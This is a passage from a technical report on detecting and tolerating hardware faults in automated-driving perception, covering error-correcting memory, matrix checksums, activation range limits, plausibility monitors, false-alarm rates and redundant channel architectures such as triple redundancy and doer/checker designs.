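| Detection: three bad frames in a row | 100 ms |
| Decision: repeat one frame to see whether the fault persists | 33 ms |
| Switchover: wait for the backup's next object list | 33 ms |
| Switchover: compute a new path and steering command | 100 ms |
| Total | 267 ms |

This total fits within half a second but exceeds the 200 ms that Schmid and colleagues give for the BMW system. Detecting the fault in one frame instead of three would bring it to 200 ms, with no margin. The budget also assumes that the backup computer is already running, because starting it would take seconds.

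Checks also have to share computing time with the network. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) cite an object detector that needed 25.5 ms per frame, which left less than 8 ms for fault protection before the next frame arrived.

### Checks built into the hardware

**Error-correcting memory** stores check bits with each word of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the groups that contain it no longer match their check bits, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the bit. For a 32-bit word, six check bits can identify any single flip, and a seventh distinguishes one flip from two. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a neural accelerator for satellites, uses seven check bits per 32-bit word on its memory port, which adds 22% to the number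 of bits.

Error-correcting memory would therefore raise an alarm for the double flips that Zhao and colleagues injected into OpenPilot's weights, and the system could reload the weights from a clean copy. Three or more flips in one word may go undetected or cause the circuit to "correct" the wrong bit. Error-correcting memory also cannot detect an arithmetic mistake, because it stores the wrong result as given. The GPU that Tung and colleagues simulated had protected memory and still produced thousands of silent corruptions.

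**Lockstep processors** are two cores that run the same program, often a few clock cycles apart, while a comparator checks that their outputs match. The offset makes one voltage dip less likely to cause the same error in both. The comparator can catch a fault in either core within microseconds. It can't catch a design bug that both cores share or bad data that both receive, and a mismatch does not show which core is right.

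Lockstep doubles the circuitry, which is reasonable for the small processor that runs the checks and decides when to switch, but much harder to justify for a large accelerator. *Safe-NEureka* offers a compromise by letting software turn redundancy on or off between jobs. After an error, the hardware repeats only the affected tile, a small block of a layer's computation.

**Periodic self-tests** feed known inputs through a circuit and compare the results with stored answers. They can find permanent faults but miss a transient fault that disappears between tests. If a complete test takes 20 ms and the accelerator has 2 ms free per frame, a full pass takes ten frames, or a third of a second, so the test may not reach a broken multiplier until most of the half-second has passed. Self-tests are more useful for finding latent faults in a backup, where a delay of seconds or even minutes matters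 little. The simplest self-test uses a stored image with a known answer, and would have exposed the classifier stuck on "bird".

### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, which a method called algorithm-based fault tolerance can check with little extra computation. For example, if the weight matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the activation matrix *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

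The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by *B* gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of *C*. They do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a flipped bit turns 43 into 47, the first column adds up to 66 and the check fails. The same procedure for rows shows that the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93. The error must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting the excess of 4 restores the correct value. *Special Session* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fault-tolerant deep learning, describes this use of row and column sums to repair a single error.

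The method's relative overhead shrinks as matrices grow. One checksum row adds 50% more multiplications in this example but only 0.2% more for 512 by 512 matrices. The total overhead is higher because the sums also need extra additions and memory accesses. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of language models, therefore applies checksums only to selected layers.

A checksum can miss a fault in several ways:

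- **Errors can cancel.** If 19 becomes 23 while 43 becomes 39, the column still adds up to 62, although the row sums reveal both errors. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), one existing scheme caught none of ten injected faults of one type when the errors were confined to a single row.
- **The checksum can contain the same error as the product.** If the weight 3 becomes 7 in memory and the chip then adds up the columns of the damaged matrix, both sides of the first comparison give 82 and the check passes. The developer should calculate the weight sums before the car leaves the factory and store them separately.
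- **A control fault can set both the product and the checksum to zero.** They then agree, so a different part of the chip should calculate the expected value.
- **Only linear operations have this property.** Activation functions, for example, need another form of protection.

Rounding also complicates checks on floating-point numbers, because it makes the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware. The threshold must be high enough to ignore rounding and low enough to catch real errors (*V-ABFT*, 2026). Eight-bit accelerators avoid this problem because integer addition is exact, so checksums suit them especially well.

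### Limits on activation values

A method that takes less computation is to reject numbers that are too large to be right. Chen and colleagues called their version Ranger. They recorded the largest activation in each layer while the network processed a fifth of its training data, then clipped any larger activation to that value. In one example, a fault changed a network's steering output from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91.

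Ranger was tested on six image classifiers and two steering networks that used 32-bit fixed-point numbers. Each run flipped one random bit in an operation's output. Ranger reduced silent corruption from 14.92% to 0.44% of faults in the classifiers, from 24.98% to 0.49% in one steering network, and from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other. It added only 0.53% to the number of arithmetic operations. However, the tests assumed that memory was protected and that control logic never failed.

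Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the limits to detect faults, with any activation outside its limit triggering an alarm. They flipped random bits in the weights or activations of three 32-bit floating-point classifiers. Precision here is the share of alarms that coincided with a wrong classification, and recall is the share of wrong classifications that triggered an alarm.

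| Network | Weight faults: precision, recall | Activation faults: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7%, 99.7% | 98.0%, 100% |
| VGG-16 | 99.9%, 99.7% | 82.0%, 100% |
| AlexNet | 100%, 98.9% | 91.3%, 99.4% |

Setting excessive values to zero worked better than clipping them to the limit, especially for weight faults, because clipping leaves a strong false signal.

These results are impressive, but both studies injected the kind of fault that range limits handle best. In the 2021 study, over 99% of the harmful weight faults were flips of the highest exponent bit. In Tung and colleagues' GPU study, about half of the wrong values were zeros, which are within almost any limit. Some of the other values might exceed a limit, and one is enough to trigger an alarm, so the share of faults that range limits would catch is unknown.

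*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) compares flipped weights with permanent faults in the registers and arithmetic units of a real GPU. The GPU faults were imitated by altering the program's instructions. Flipped weights changed the network's answer in at most 10% of cases, while the more realistic GPU faults changed it in up to 31%. For one network, ResNet18, Ranger increased the share of wrong answers under the GPU faults.

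Eight-bit networks benefit even less, although Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work on them too. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that in 91% of activation layers, Ranger's limits were the same ones that eight-bit arithmetic already enforces.

Later work has tried to improve on simple limits in several ways:

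- Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024), in *Global Clipper*, extended the limits to more layers of transformer-based object detectors, where ordinary limits had left many phantom objects. For activation faults in one detector, the share of images with faulty detections fell to nearly zero. The tests still used 32-bit numbers and flips in their highest bits.
- Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, monitored the whole distribution of activations. A block of zeros might shift the middle of the distribution without creating a new maximum. The monitor reached about 96% precision and 98% recall while adding as little as 0.3% to the running time, but its hardware tests again used single bit flips.
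- *EPSILON* (2025) compares each layer with a statistical signature of its normal behaviour and adjusts the threshold to the layer's importance.
- Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, check whether the scores for different classes fit together in the usual way. Their detector was over 90% accurate for single errors in a classifier's parameters, and it does not depend on any value being too large.
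- *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) trains networks to tolerate zeros. It assumes arithmetic circuits that detect their own errors and discard the affected part of a sum, so that a zero becomes the intended response to a fault.

Given the GPU findings, checksums are a better safeguard than any of these statistical monitors, because they detect a wrong value whatever its size. In the earlier example, replacing 43 with zero changes the column sum from 62 to 19. Range limits are still worth including on a floating-point chip because they add little overhead, but a safety case should not rely on them as the main detector. They should also record each violation, since clipping could otherwise hide a permanent fault.

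### Repeating the inference

The computer can also process the same frame twice and compare the answers. A transient error in an activation will almost certainly not recur in exactly the same form, so the answers differ. A stuck multiplier or a damaged weight can give the same wrong answer both times.

Running the 25.5 ms detector twice per frame takes 51 ms, which cuts its maximum rate from 39 to fewer than 20 frames a second. Full repetition is therefore best kept for frames that another check has already flagged. A designer can also repeat only a small, sensitive part of the network. Chen and colleagues suggest duplicating the last layer, which Ranger cannot protect and which holds only 0.0047% of the values in one of their networks. Running the second computation on different multipliers would also expose many permanent faults.

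### Plausibility checks

Plausibility checks test whether the finished object list fits the other sensors and the previous frames. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) presents a lightweight monitor that does both. It divides the surroundings into a grid and uses lidar to mark the occupied cells. An occupied cell with no listed object suggests a missed object, and a listed object over empty cells suggests a false detection. A second check compares each object with its earlier frames and flags implausible movements, such as an acceleration above 7 m/s².

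In simulated traffic, the monitor achieved precision and recall above 90% for position errors larger than 0.7 m, brief speed errors above 2 m/s and permanent speed errors above 6 m/s. The 6 m/s threshold is too high, since Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of about 3 m/s safety-critical. The history check missed permanent position errors entirely, because an object always reported one metre too far away still appears to move plausibly. The lidar check caught those errors but could not verify objects hidden behind others.

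These figures describe objects in the wrong place or at the wrong speed. The 2021 experiments did not measure how often the monitor noticed a missing pedestrian, though an earlier study of a heavier monitor did. The errors were also inserted into a perfect object list from the simulator, so a list from a real network could produce more confusing cases.

The two checks together took about 31 ms on a small processor of a type suited to safety certification. The history check may also need two sensor updates to reveal an error, which takes up to 200 ms at ten updates a second. Plausibility checks are therefore too slow to be the only detector, but they can catch errors that every check inside the chip has missed, including some misperceptions that occur when the hardware is working correctly.

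### False alarms

A false alarm can make a car stop in a motorway lane for no reason, so it is a safety cost as well as a nuisance. The fleet of 100,000 cars from the earlier example, each driven for 500 hours a year, processes 5.4 trillion frames annually from one 30-frame-per-second camera per car. If every false alarm caused a stop, the totals would be:

| False alarms | Unneeded stops per year |
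|---|---|
| 1 in a million frames | 5.4 million |
| 1 in a billion frames | 5,400 |
| 1 in 100 billion frames | 54 |

The same fleet would have only about 50 real chip faults a year, so even with one false alarm per billion frames, more than 99% of stops would be unnecessary.

Published detectors are far from meeting these rates. The distribution monitor from 2023 correctly passed 99.6 to 99.8% of negative cases, averaged over the types of fault. If it performed the same in ordinary driving, it would give a false alarm every 8 to 17 seconds. Buerkle and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 0.5% for their history check, and no false alarms for the lidar check with position noise up to about 0.3 m. High precision in an experiment is a poor guide to precision in a fleet, because faults are far more frequent in the experiment than in normal driving.

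Requiring several bad frames in a row before declaring a fault reduces false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag three given successive frames once in a billion times. This is the main reason for spending 100 ms on detection. But spray from a lorry can confuse a sensor for several seconds, so the mistakes are often not independent and the benefit is smaller.

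A better remedy is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A lockstep mismatch almost certainly means that hardware has malfunctioned, while an odd movement in the object list may just be a cyclist swerving. The weaker signal should first trigger a check that takes little computation, such as repeating the frame or comparing it with another sensor. Even a correct hardware alarm can be unnecessary if the error is harmless. *ReaLM* (2025), a paper on language models, criticises exact checksum comparisons for ignoring how well networks tolerate small errors. Its method recomputes only when the error statistics justify it.

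### Retrying or switching

For a transient fault, the best combination is error-correcting memory with checksums and an immediate retry. Repeating one tile usually takes a small fraction of the frame time, so the planner may never receive a wrong object list. If the system has to repeat the whole frame, tracking software can predict the objects' positions for 33 ms, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 1.2 m.

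A retry does not remove a permanent fault. If the same part of the chip fails three times within a second, radiation is very unlikely to be the cause. The lockstep processor should then block the accelerator's output and switch to the backup. It needs a strict limit on retries, because repeating a faulty calculation can use up the whole half-second.

Damaged stored data can look like a permanent fault even though the circuit is intact. Reloading 25 million eight-bit weights takes about 25 ms from storage that delivers one gigabyte per second, so a reload can fit into the time budget. The "bird" fault was in a part of the accelerator's state that the system did not refresh between images, so processing the same image again would probably have produced "bird" again. A restart might clear such a fault, but the backup would have to drive during the restart.

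| Fault | Check most likely to catch it quickly | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient error in a multiplication | Checksum | Repeat the tile |
| One flipped bit in a stored weight | Error-correcting memory | Correct it and continue |
| Several flipped bits in stored weights | Error-correcting memory or a stored weight sum | Reload the weights |
| Stuck multiplier | Repeated checksum failure, confirmed by a self-test | Isolate the accelerator and switch |
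| Hung accelerator | Timer | Switch, then restart |
| Corrupted control state | Checksum calculated elsewhere, or a plausibility check | Retry once, then switch and restart |

A system can isolate a fault without discarding the whole accelerator. Liu and colleagues describe designs that bypass a broken multiplier, replacing its result with zero, and others that recompute its work on spare units. Bypassing can reduce accuracy enough that the network needs retraining for that chip, which is impossible during a drive. Spare units avoid retraining, but they help only if the checks can locate the broken multiplier and the fault is not in the control logic that all the multipliers share.

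## Arranging redundant channels

When a check finds a fault in the perception computer, the car needs another channel to switch to. Most proposed designs duplicate the planner as well as perception, so the outputs they compare are often planned paths instead of object lists.

### Two identical channels

Suppose two identical computers process the same camera frame and a comparator checks their object lists. One list contains a pedestrian 22 metres ahead and the other does not. As with lockstep cores, the mismatch shows that there is a fault but not which computer has it. One may have missed a real pedestrian, or the other may have reported one that is not there. The system has to block both lists and stop the car without using either.

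A plain pair therefore catches wrong output but loses perception about twice as often as a single computer. The designer could instead let the planner use whichever list arrives first. The car would then keep perception if it lost one computer, but the planner could use a wrong list from a faulty computer.

Self-diagnosis removes some of this conflict. A channel that detects its own faults, using means such as checksums or lockstep processors, can block its own output and leave the driving to the other channel. Schorn describes two ways to arrange such a pair. In "one out of two with diagnostics", only the active channel sends its output while the other is on standby. In "two out of two with diagnostics", both send, and the receiver, such as the steering actuator, selects between them. Keeping the standby channel switched off saves energy and reduces wear, but the motorway car cannot wait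 for it to start.

The two channels need not be equal. Schorn also describes a hybrid design that pairs a closely monitored main computer with a "limp-home" system, which can be simpler because it only has to work until the car has stopped.

All these pairs depend on how many faults the self-diagnosis catches. If a channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and 30% of its failures produce wrong output, diagnostics that catch 99% of those still miss 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour (30 FIT), three times the ASIL D limit. For better protection, a designer can add a third channel, so that two working channels can outvote a faulty one, or an independent checker that tests whether an output is safe.

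*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs of this kind for a Level 4 motorway pilot. In each design, two identical simple units choose which output reaches the actuators, so the car can tolerate the failure of one. If no output is usable, the car performs a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance.

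### Triple redundancy

Triple modular redundancy uses three channels, each of which performs the whole driving task. A voter forwards the output that at least two channels support. If channel B stops producing output, A and C still agree and the car drives on. If B instead misses a pedestrian and plans to continue at full speed, A and C both plan to brake, so the voter forwards their plan.

Voting is simple when the channels are exact copies, because the voter can require identical outputs. Drago and colleagues model channels with different software, which makes a shared bug less likely but causes small differences in output even when nothing is wrong. One channel might place a pedestrian at 21.8 metres and another at 22.3. The voter therefore has to be inexact, treating outputs as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. Healthy channels fail to form a majority if the tolerance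 is too small, and the voter accepts errors if it is too large.

No choice of tolerance solves the problem when there are several good ways to drive. If a car is stopped ahead, one channel may plan to pass it on the left, another to pass it on the right, and the third to stop behind it. All three plans are safe, but no two agree. Averaging left and right would steer into the stopped car, so the voter outputs nothing and the automated car performs the stored stop. Closer coordination would make the channels agree more often, but Schorn points out that it also makes them depend on one another, which weakens the reason for having three.

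A second fault is more dangerous. If two channels have stopped producing output, the voter in this design passes on the third channel's output unchecked. Two channels that make the same error also outvote a third that is working correctly.

### Separating driving from checking

In a doer/checker design, one channel drives and another checks its plans. The checker only has to determine whether the proposed path is safe, not produce the same path, so passing on the left and passing on the right can both be acceptable.

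#### Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback

TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* explains a design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. A primary channel plans normal driving, and a fallback channel continuously plans a safe stop. A monitor compares both plans with its own model of the surroundings and reports the result to the decision units.

If the primary channel stops sending plans, the decision units use the fallback's plan, which stops the car. If the primary channel misses the pedestrian, the monitor rejects its plan because the path runs through an occupied spot, and the fallback again stops the car. The decision units also forward the plans they receive to the monitor. This catches a faulty channel that sends the monitor a harmless plan and the decision units a dangerous one.

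#### Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback

Here each driving channel has its own checker, called a safety gate. The primary channel and its gate form one layer. A second gate and a "safing" channel, which can bring the car to a stop, form another. The selectors switch to the safing layer if the primary channel stops producing output or if its gate rejects a plan, such as a path through the pedestrian.

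#### AD-EYE

*AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019) describes a simulation platform of the same name for testing safety concepts early in development. The case study used a nominal channel for normal driving and a separate safety channel. The safety channel plans over a much shorter period because its only goal is to stop the car as safely as possible.

In the version Drago and colleagues model, the safety channel has two parts. Channel 2a uses simplified perception to set limits on what channel 1 may do. Channel 2b plans the stop, and nothing checks its plan. If channel 1 stops sending output, the selectors switch to 2b. If channel 1 misses a pedestrian and exceeds the limits, 2a triggers the same switch.

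Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) make a good case for this unequal division in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*. They argue that duplicating the main driving function may improve availability but leaves the problem of showing that such a complex function is safe, so they want the supervising channel to be simpler, deterministic and easy to inspect.

#### When the checker or the backup fails

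The three doer/checker designs respond in much the same way when the main channel fails. They differ more when another part fails:

| Design | Main checker falls silent | Backup falls silent | How dangerous output can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | Has no separate checker | Car drives on with two channels | Two channels make the same error, or the last working channel is wrong |
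| Channel-wise | Stored stop | Primary channel stops the car | The monitor approves a dangerous plan |
| Layer-wise | Safing layer stops the car | Car drives on | The active layer's gate approves a dangerous plan |
| AD-EYE | Stored stop | Channel 1 stops the car | The limits are too loose, or 2b's plan is dangerous |

A checker that wrongly approves plans has a latent fault, so the car needs to test its checkers regularly, for example by giving them plans that they should reject.

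TTTech Auto used a program that explores every failure scenario in a model of the channel-wise design, and reports that the design is safe. This is strong evidence about the switching logic, but it can't show that the monitor and the primary channel in a real car fail independently, because that depends on how engineers build them. Fu and colleagues (2020) object that one published doer/checker design depends on an ideal monitor. They spread monitoring over several layers so that the car can still reach a degraded mode when a monitor is faulty.

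### Comparing the four designs

Drago and colleagues represent each design as a set of parts that fail at random. Complex parts, such as driving channels and monitors, fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and simple parts, such as voters and selectors, at 10⁻⁶. After a failure, the car keeps working, enters a safe state (a controlled stop), or enters an unsafe one. They calculate the probability of each state at several points up to 35,000 operating hours, and which state the car ends in if it drives until it fails.

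| Assumption | Baseline | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complex-part failures that are independent | 87.5% | 80 to 95% |
| Share of failures that produce wrong output | 30% | 10 to 50% |
| Chance that the stored stop succeeds | 85% | 75 to 95% |
| Disagreements between healthy channels (triple redundancy only) | No single value | 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per hour |

The baseline results put the designs in this order:

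| Design | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Time in operation | Chance of a safe ending in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Highest | Behind triple redundancy with low or medium disagreement | Similar to triple redundancy with low disagreement |
| Channel-wise | Second | Shorter than AD-EYE | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Below channel-wise | Between layer-wise and channel-wise | Highest |
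| Triple redundancy, low disagreement | Falls behind channel-wise over time | Among the longest | Low |
| Triple redundancy, medium disagreement | Below AD-EYE | Among the longest | Low |
| Triple redundancy, high disagreement | Lowest | Shortest | Higher than with less disagreement |

The layer-wise design is the safest over the studied period but compares poorly in the long run. It lets the vehicle keep driving after the backup is lost, and most of the danger comes when another part later fails. Triple redundancy with low or medium disagreement has the same weakness. The channel-wise design stops the vehicle after the first detected failure, leaving less time for a second.

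A car used for 10,000 hours will never reach the long run of this model, although a robotaxi that drives 12 hours a day reaches 35,000 hours in eight years. The model also leaves out repair, which matters more. Suppose a car with triple redundancy may drive for at most one hour after losing a channel. With the baseline rates, the first independent failure occurs at a rate of 3 × 8.75 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the chance of a second within the next hour is 2 × 8.75 × 10⁻⁶. The product is about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or less than 0.5 FIT. For independent faults, a repair rule would therefore remove most of the long-run disadvantage of designs that keep driving.

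#### How much disagreement triple redundancy can stand

At the high disagreement rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, channels disagree once in 10,000 hours, or about once in a car's life. That is enough to make triple redundancy the worst of the designs. If every disagreement triggers the stored stop and 15% of those stops fail, healthy channels alone cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ unsafe outcomes per hour, which is higher than the failure rate of a complex part. Even at the lowest disagreement rate tested, the rate of unsafe outcomes is 150 FIT, 15 times the ASIL D limit.

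A designer can reduce this problem by making the stored stop more reliable or by giving the car a better response when the channels disagree. The problem is still a strong objection to a plain vote between three different neural channels, because nobody has shown that such channels disagree only once in the life of a car.

#### Varying the other assumptions

When more failures produce wrong output, triple redundancy and the layer-wise design end in an unsafe state more often, because both let the vehicle keep driving after a failure. The effect is stronger for the layer-wise design. The channel-wise design and AD-EYE are barely affected in the long run.

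These two designs operate for longer when more failures produce wrong output, but this is not always an improvement. In the channel-wise design, a silent monitor triggers the stored stop at once, while some wrong outputs lead to a slower, controlled stop. In AD-EYE, a faulty channel 2b may go unnoticed, so the car keeps driving without a sound backup.

Raising the success rate of the stored stop makes safe endings more likely, especially for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which use it most.

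All the designs operated for longer when a larger proportion of failures was shared between channels. This is probably because the model counts a shared failure as a single event, even if it disables several channels, so failures come less often but disable more channels at once. With three channels, there are about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ failure events per hour when 95% of failures are independent and 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ when 80% are.

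The chance of a safe ending hardly changed, but this result depends on how the model treats shared failures. A bug that causes the same error in two channels defeats a vote immediately, and one that affects both a driving channel and its checker lets a dangerous plan through. The comparison therefore does not show that shared failures are harmless.

#### How far to trust the ranking

The team assumed the failure rates, using preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with an industry working group. It gave all complex parts the same rate because no reliable data justified different ones. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out an important possible advantage of AD-EYE, whose simpler safety channel might fail less often than a full driving channel. The model also omits ageing and the delay before a system detects a fault, and nobody has checked its results against real vehicles.

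Two of the five researchers, Moritz Antlanger and Sascha Drenkelforth, work for TTTech Auto, which promotes Kopetz's channel-wise design and analyses safety architectures for clients. Kopetz's design came second on safety and operated for less time than the layer-wise design, so the ranking does not obviously favour the company.

The ranking of the designs is more useful than any absolute probability. It supports a layer-wise design for a car that will be repaired soon after its first fault. If an operator might keep using a damaged car, the channel-wise design is better because it stops the car.

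### Faults that disable both channels

All these designs lose much of their value if a single cause disables several channels. A simple calculation shows how much.

Take two channels that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, with 12.5% of failures shared. When one channel fails, the other has to work for one minute while the car stops. The independent failure rate of each channel is

0.875 × 10⁻⁵ = 8.75 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

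Either channel can fail first, and the other then has to fail within 1/60 of an hour. The rate at which independent faults disable both is

2 × 8.75 × 10⁻⁶ × (8.75 × 10⁻⁶ / 60) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹² per hour.

A shared cause disables both at once, at a rate of

0.125 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Shared causes are therefore about 490,000 times as frequent as two independent faults. The fleet of 100,000 cars from the earlier examples, each driven for 500 hours a year, would lose both channels to a shared cause about 62 times a year and to independent faults about once in 7,800 years.

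The total of 1,250 FIT is 125 times the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. Shortening the stop from one minute to 30 seconds makes almost no difference, because it halves only a negligible part of the total. A third identical channel does not help if the same cause disables it too. Shared failures can make up no more than 0.1% of failures if channels this unreliable are to meet the limit, or 1% if each channel fails at only 1,000 FIT.

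The calculation assumes that the backup is working when the first fault occurs. If the car tests its backup only every 1,000 hours, the backup will be broken about 0.44% of the time. This adds 38 FIT, which alone is too much for ASIL D. More frequent tests easily fix this problem, but no similar fix exists for failures with a shared cause.

These causes include a common power supply, an overheated enclosure, a damaged cable duct and a faulty software update sent to both computers. Designers can separate many of the physical parts. Schorn describes a pair of channels with different hardware, one built on an Infineon Aurix safety controller and the other on two ARM microcontrollers that check each other in software. A design bug in one channel's hardware is then unlikely to exist in the other's.

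What remains is harder to measure, and the 12.5% figure is an assumption. Drago and colleagues took the four designs from a report that Fraunhofer has summarised, and Fraunhofer describes sufficient independence between subsystems as a key challenge. The report's working group has made arguments for independence one of its next topics. ASIL decomposition also depends on arguing that subsystems are sufficiently independent.

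### Why identical networks share blind spots

Two fault-free chips that run the same network will both miss the overturned lorry from the earlier example, because they do the same arithmetic with the same weights. The comparator then detects no disagreement, and a majority vote among three copies gives the same wrong answer.

This matters because errors on working hardware may be far more common than hardware faults. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, studied over 2,500 disengagements (cases in which a test vehicle left automated mode) that companies reported to California for 2021. Limitations of the driving system caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. This ratio is rough because the companies' descriptions were often ambiguous, and a disengagement is not necessarily dangerous. A second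 identical computer could have helped only with the disengagements caused by faults.

Giving copies of the same network slightly different images helps a little. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran one small detector, YOLOv8n, on images from simulated cameras mounted up to 60 cm to either side of a central one. The detector handled 80.6% of objects correctly with the central camera alone, and with five cameras at least one copy was right for 90.3%. An object hidden from one camera may be visible to another, but all five copies will probably miss a kind of object that the network never learned to recognise.

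### Different sensors, networks and chips

The obvious response is to make the channels different. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests combining models of different types, or training the same network on different data or from different starting values. Different chips protect against hardware design bugs. Using different sensors makes the channels even less likely to fail together, since low sun that blinds a camera has little effect on radar. In Mobileye's "True Redundancy" system, as Fu, Seemann and colleagues describe it, one channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds its own model of the surroundings.

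#### How much different networks help

Nagao and Machida measured the benefit for seven detectors on images from a driving simulator. They used two figures that do not depend on a voting rule. If *O* is the set of real and falsely detected objects in a frame and *Eᵢ* is the set that detector *i* gets wrong, then

coverage = 1 − |objects in every *Eᵢ*| / |*O*|

certainty = 1 − |objects in any *Eᵢ*| / |*O*|,

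averaged over all frames. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, which is the best any voting rule could achieve. Certainty is the share that all of them get right.

| Detectors | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 84.5% | 75.0% |
| FCOS and SSD | 92.9% | 67.8% |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv5n and YOLOv11n | 86.9% | 73.3% |
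| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD | 94.7% | 64.1% |

Three networks from the YOLO family together cover less than the two unrelated detectors FCOS and SSD. Adding a newer version of the same network is therefore a poor way to get diversity.

The table also shows that the detectors' errors are not independent. The share of objects that both detectors get wrong plus the share that at least one gets wrong equals the sum of their individual error rates. For YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, those rates average about 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong for about 4% of objects, but the actual figure is 15.5%. FCOS and SSD have similar individual error rates and are both wrong for 7.1%, still nearly twice the share expected if their errors were independent. Errors can coincide because small, distant or partly hidden objects are hard for every detector.

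These were general-purpose detectors working on single frames in one simulated town, so a production system should do much better. The comparison between similar and different networks is more likely to apply to such a system than the percentages are.

Separately written programs have the same problem. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to one specification failed together more often than they would by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and a million test inputs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three programs reduced this average to 131.

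That is a real benefit, but a vote would have failed on fewer than one input in the million if the failures had been independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Perception has similar weak points, such as a labelling guide that doesn't specify whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. Two teams that use the same guide can train very different networks that both have this gap.

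#### The price of disagreement

Diversity also makes the channels disagree more. RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD have the highest coverage in the table, but at least one of them is wrong for 36% of objects. Tracking over several frames would resolve many of these disagreements before they reached the planner. Even so, they would be far more frequent than the one per 10,000 hours that was enough to ruin triple redundancy in the model by Drago and colleagues.

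A majority vote loses much of the extra coverage because it discards any object that only one detector found. The best majority vote among all 35 three-detector combinations that Nagao and Machida tested reached an average precision of 0.571, while one of the detectors, RetinaNet, scored 0.588 alone. The fault-injection results showed that average precision can mislead, but a vote that doesn't beat its best member is hard to justify on accuracy grounds.

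The planner could instead treat an object as real if any channel reports it. This makes missed pedestrians less likely, but the planner then reacts to every channel's phantom objects. If each of two channels independently causes one needless emergency braking in 1,000 hours, the car will brake needlessly once every 500 hours. Requiring both channels to agree makes needless braking rarer but missed pedestrians more likely. Voting rules only trade one error for the other, and the right balance depends on the road. Schorn's ratings for missed and phantom objects favour accepting a report from either channel, but needless braking is riskier with a lorry close behind.

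#### Comparing plans instead of counting votes

Fu, Seemann and colleagues illustrate the weakness of voting with a vehicle that has three channels and is approaching a child crossing the road. One channel plans to stop and the other two plan to drive on, so the majority is wrong. The researchers propose testing each channel's planned path against every channel's model of the surroundings, which gives nine combinations for three channels. A path that hits a child in any of the three models gets a poor safety score, even if two channels produced it. If one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, both paths can get a good score.

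The design is called Daruma. In a supporting experiment, three driving systems, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, received the same simulated traffic. Apollo was the most capable, but in one run it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto, a simpler system for parking, tracked the same cyclist earlier. This shows that a weaker channel can sometimes make up for a stronger one's late detection. The experiment did not test whether Daruma would have switched channels at the right moment, because none of the systems controlled the car.

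Switching too readily is also a risk, because the car may stop unnecessarily if the other channels report a danger that is not there. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reduces this risk by delaying a switch when there is time, so that the other channels can correct a false alarm, and by prioritising channels that continue the journey over those that stop. It produces fewer sudden stops than alternative designs. However, the delay has to fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, which leaves room for only a few frames on the motorway curve.

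#### Cost and verification

A second kind of network needs its own training data, its own tests and its own search for conditions that cause errors. Different chips need different compilers and separate fault analyses. The developer also has to test the arbitration between channels, including cases where both are partly right. Every software update can change how the channels' errors correlate, so earlier evidence of their independence may no longer hold.

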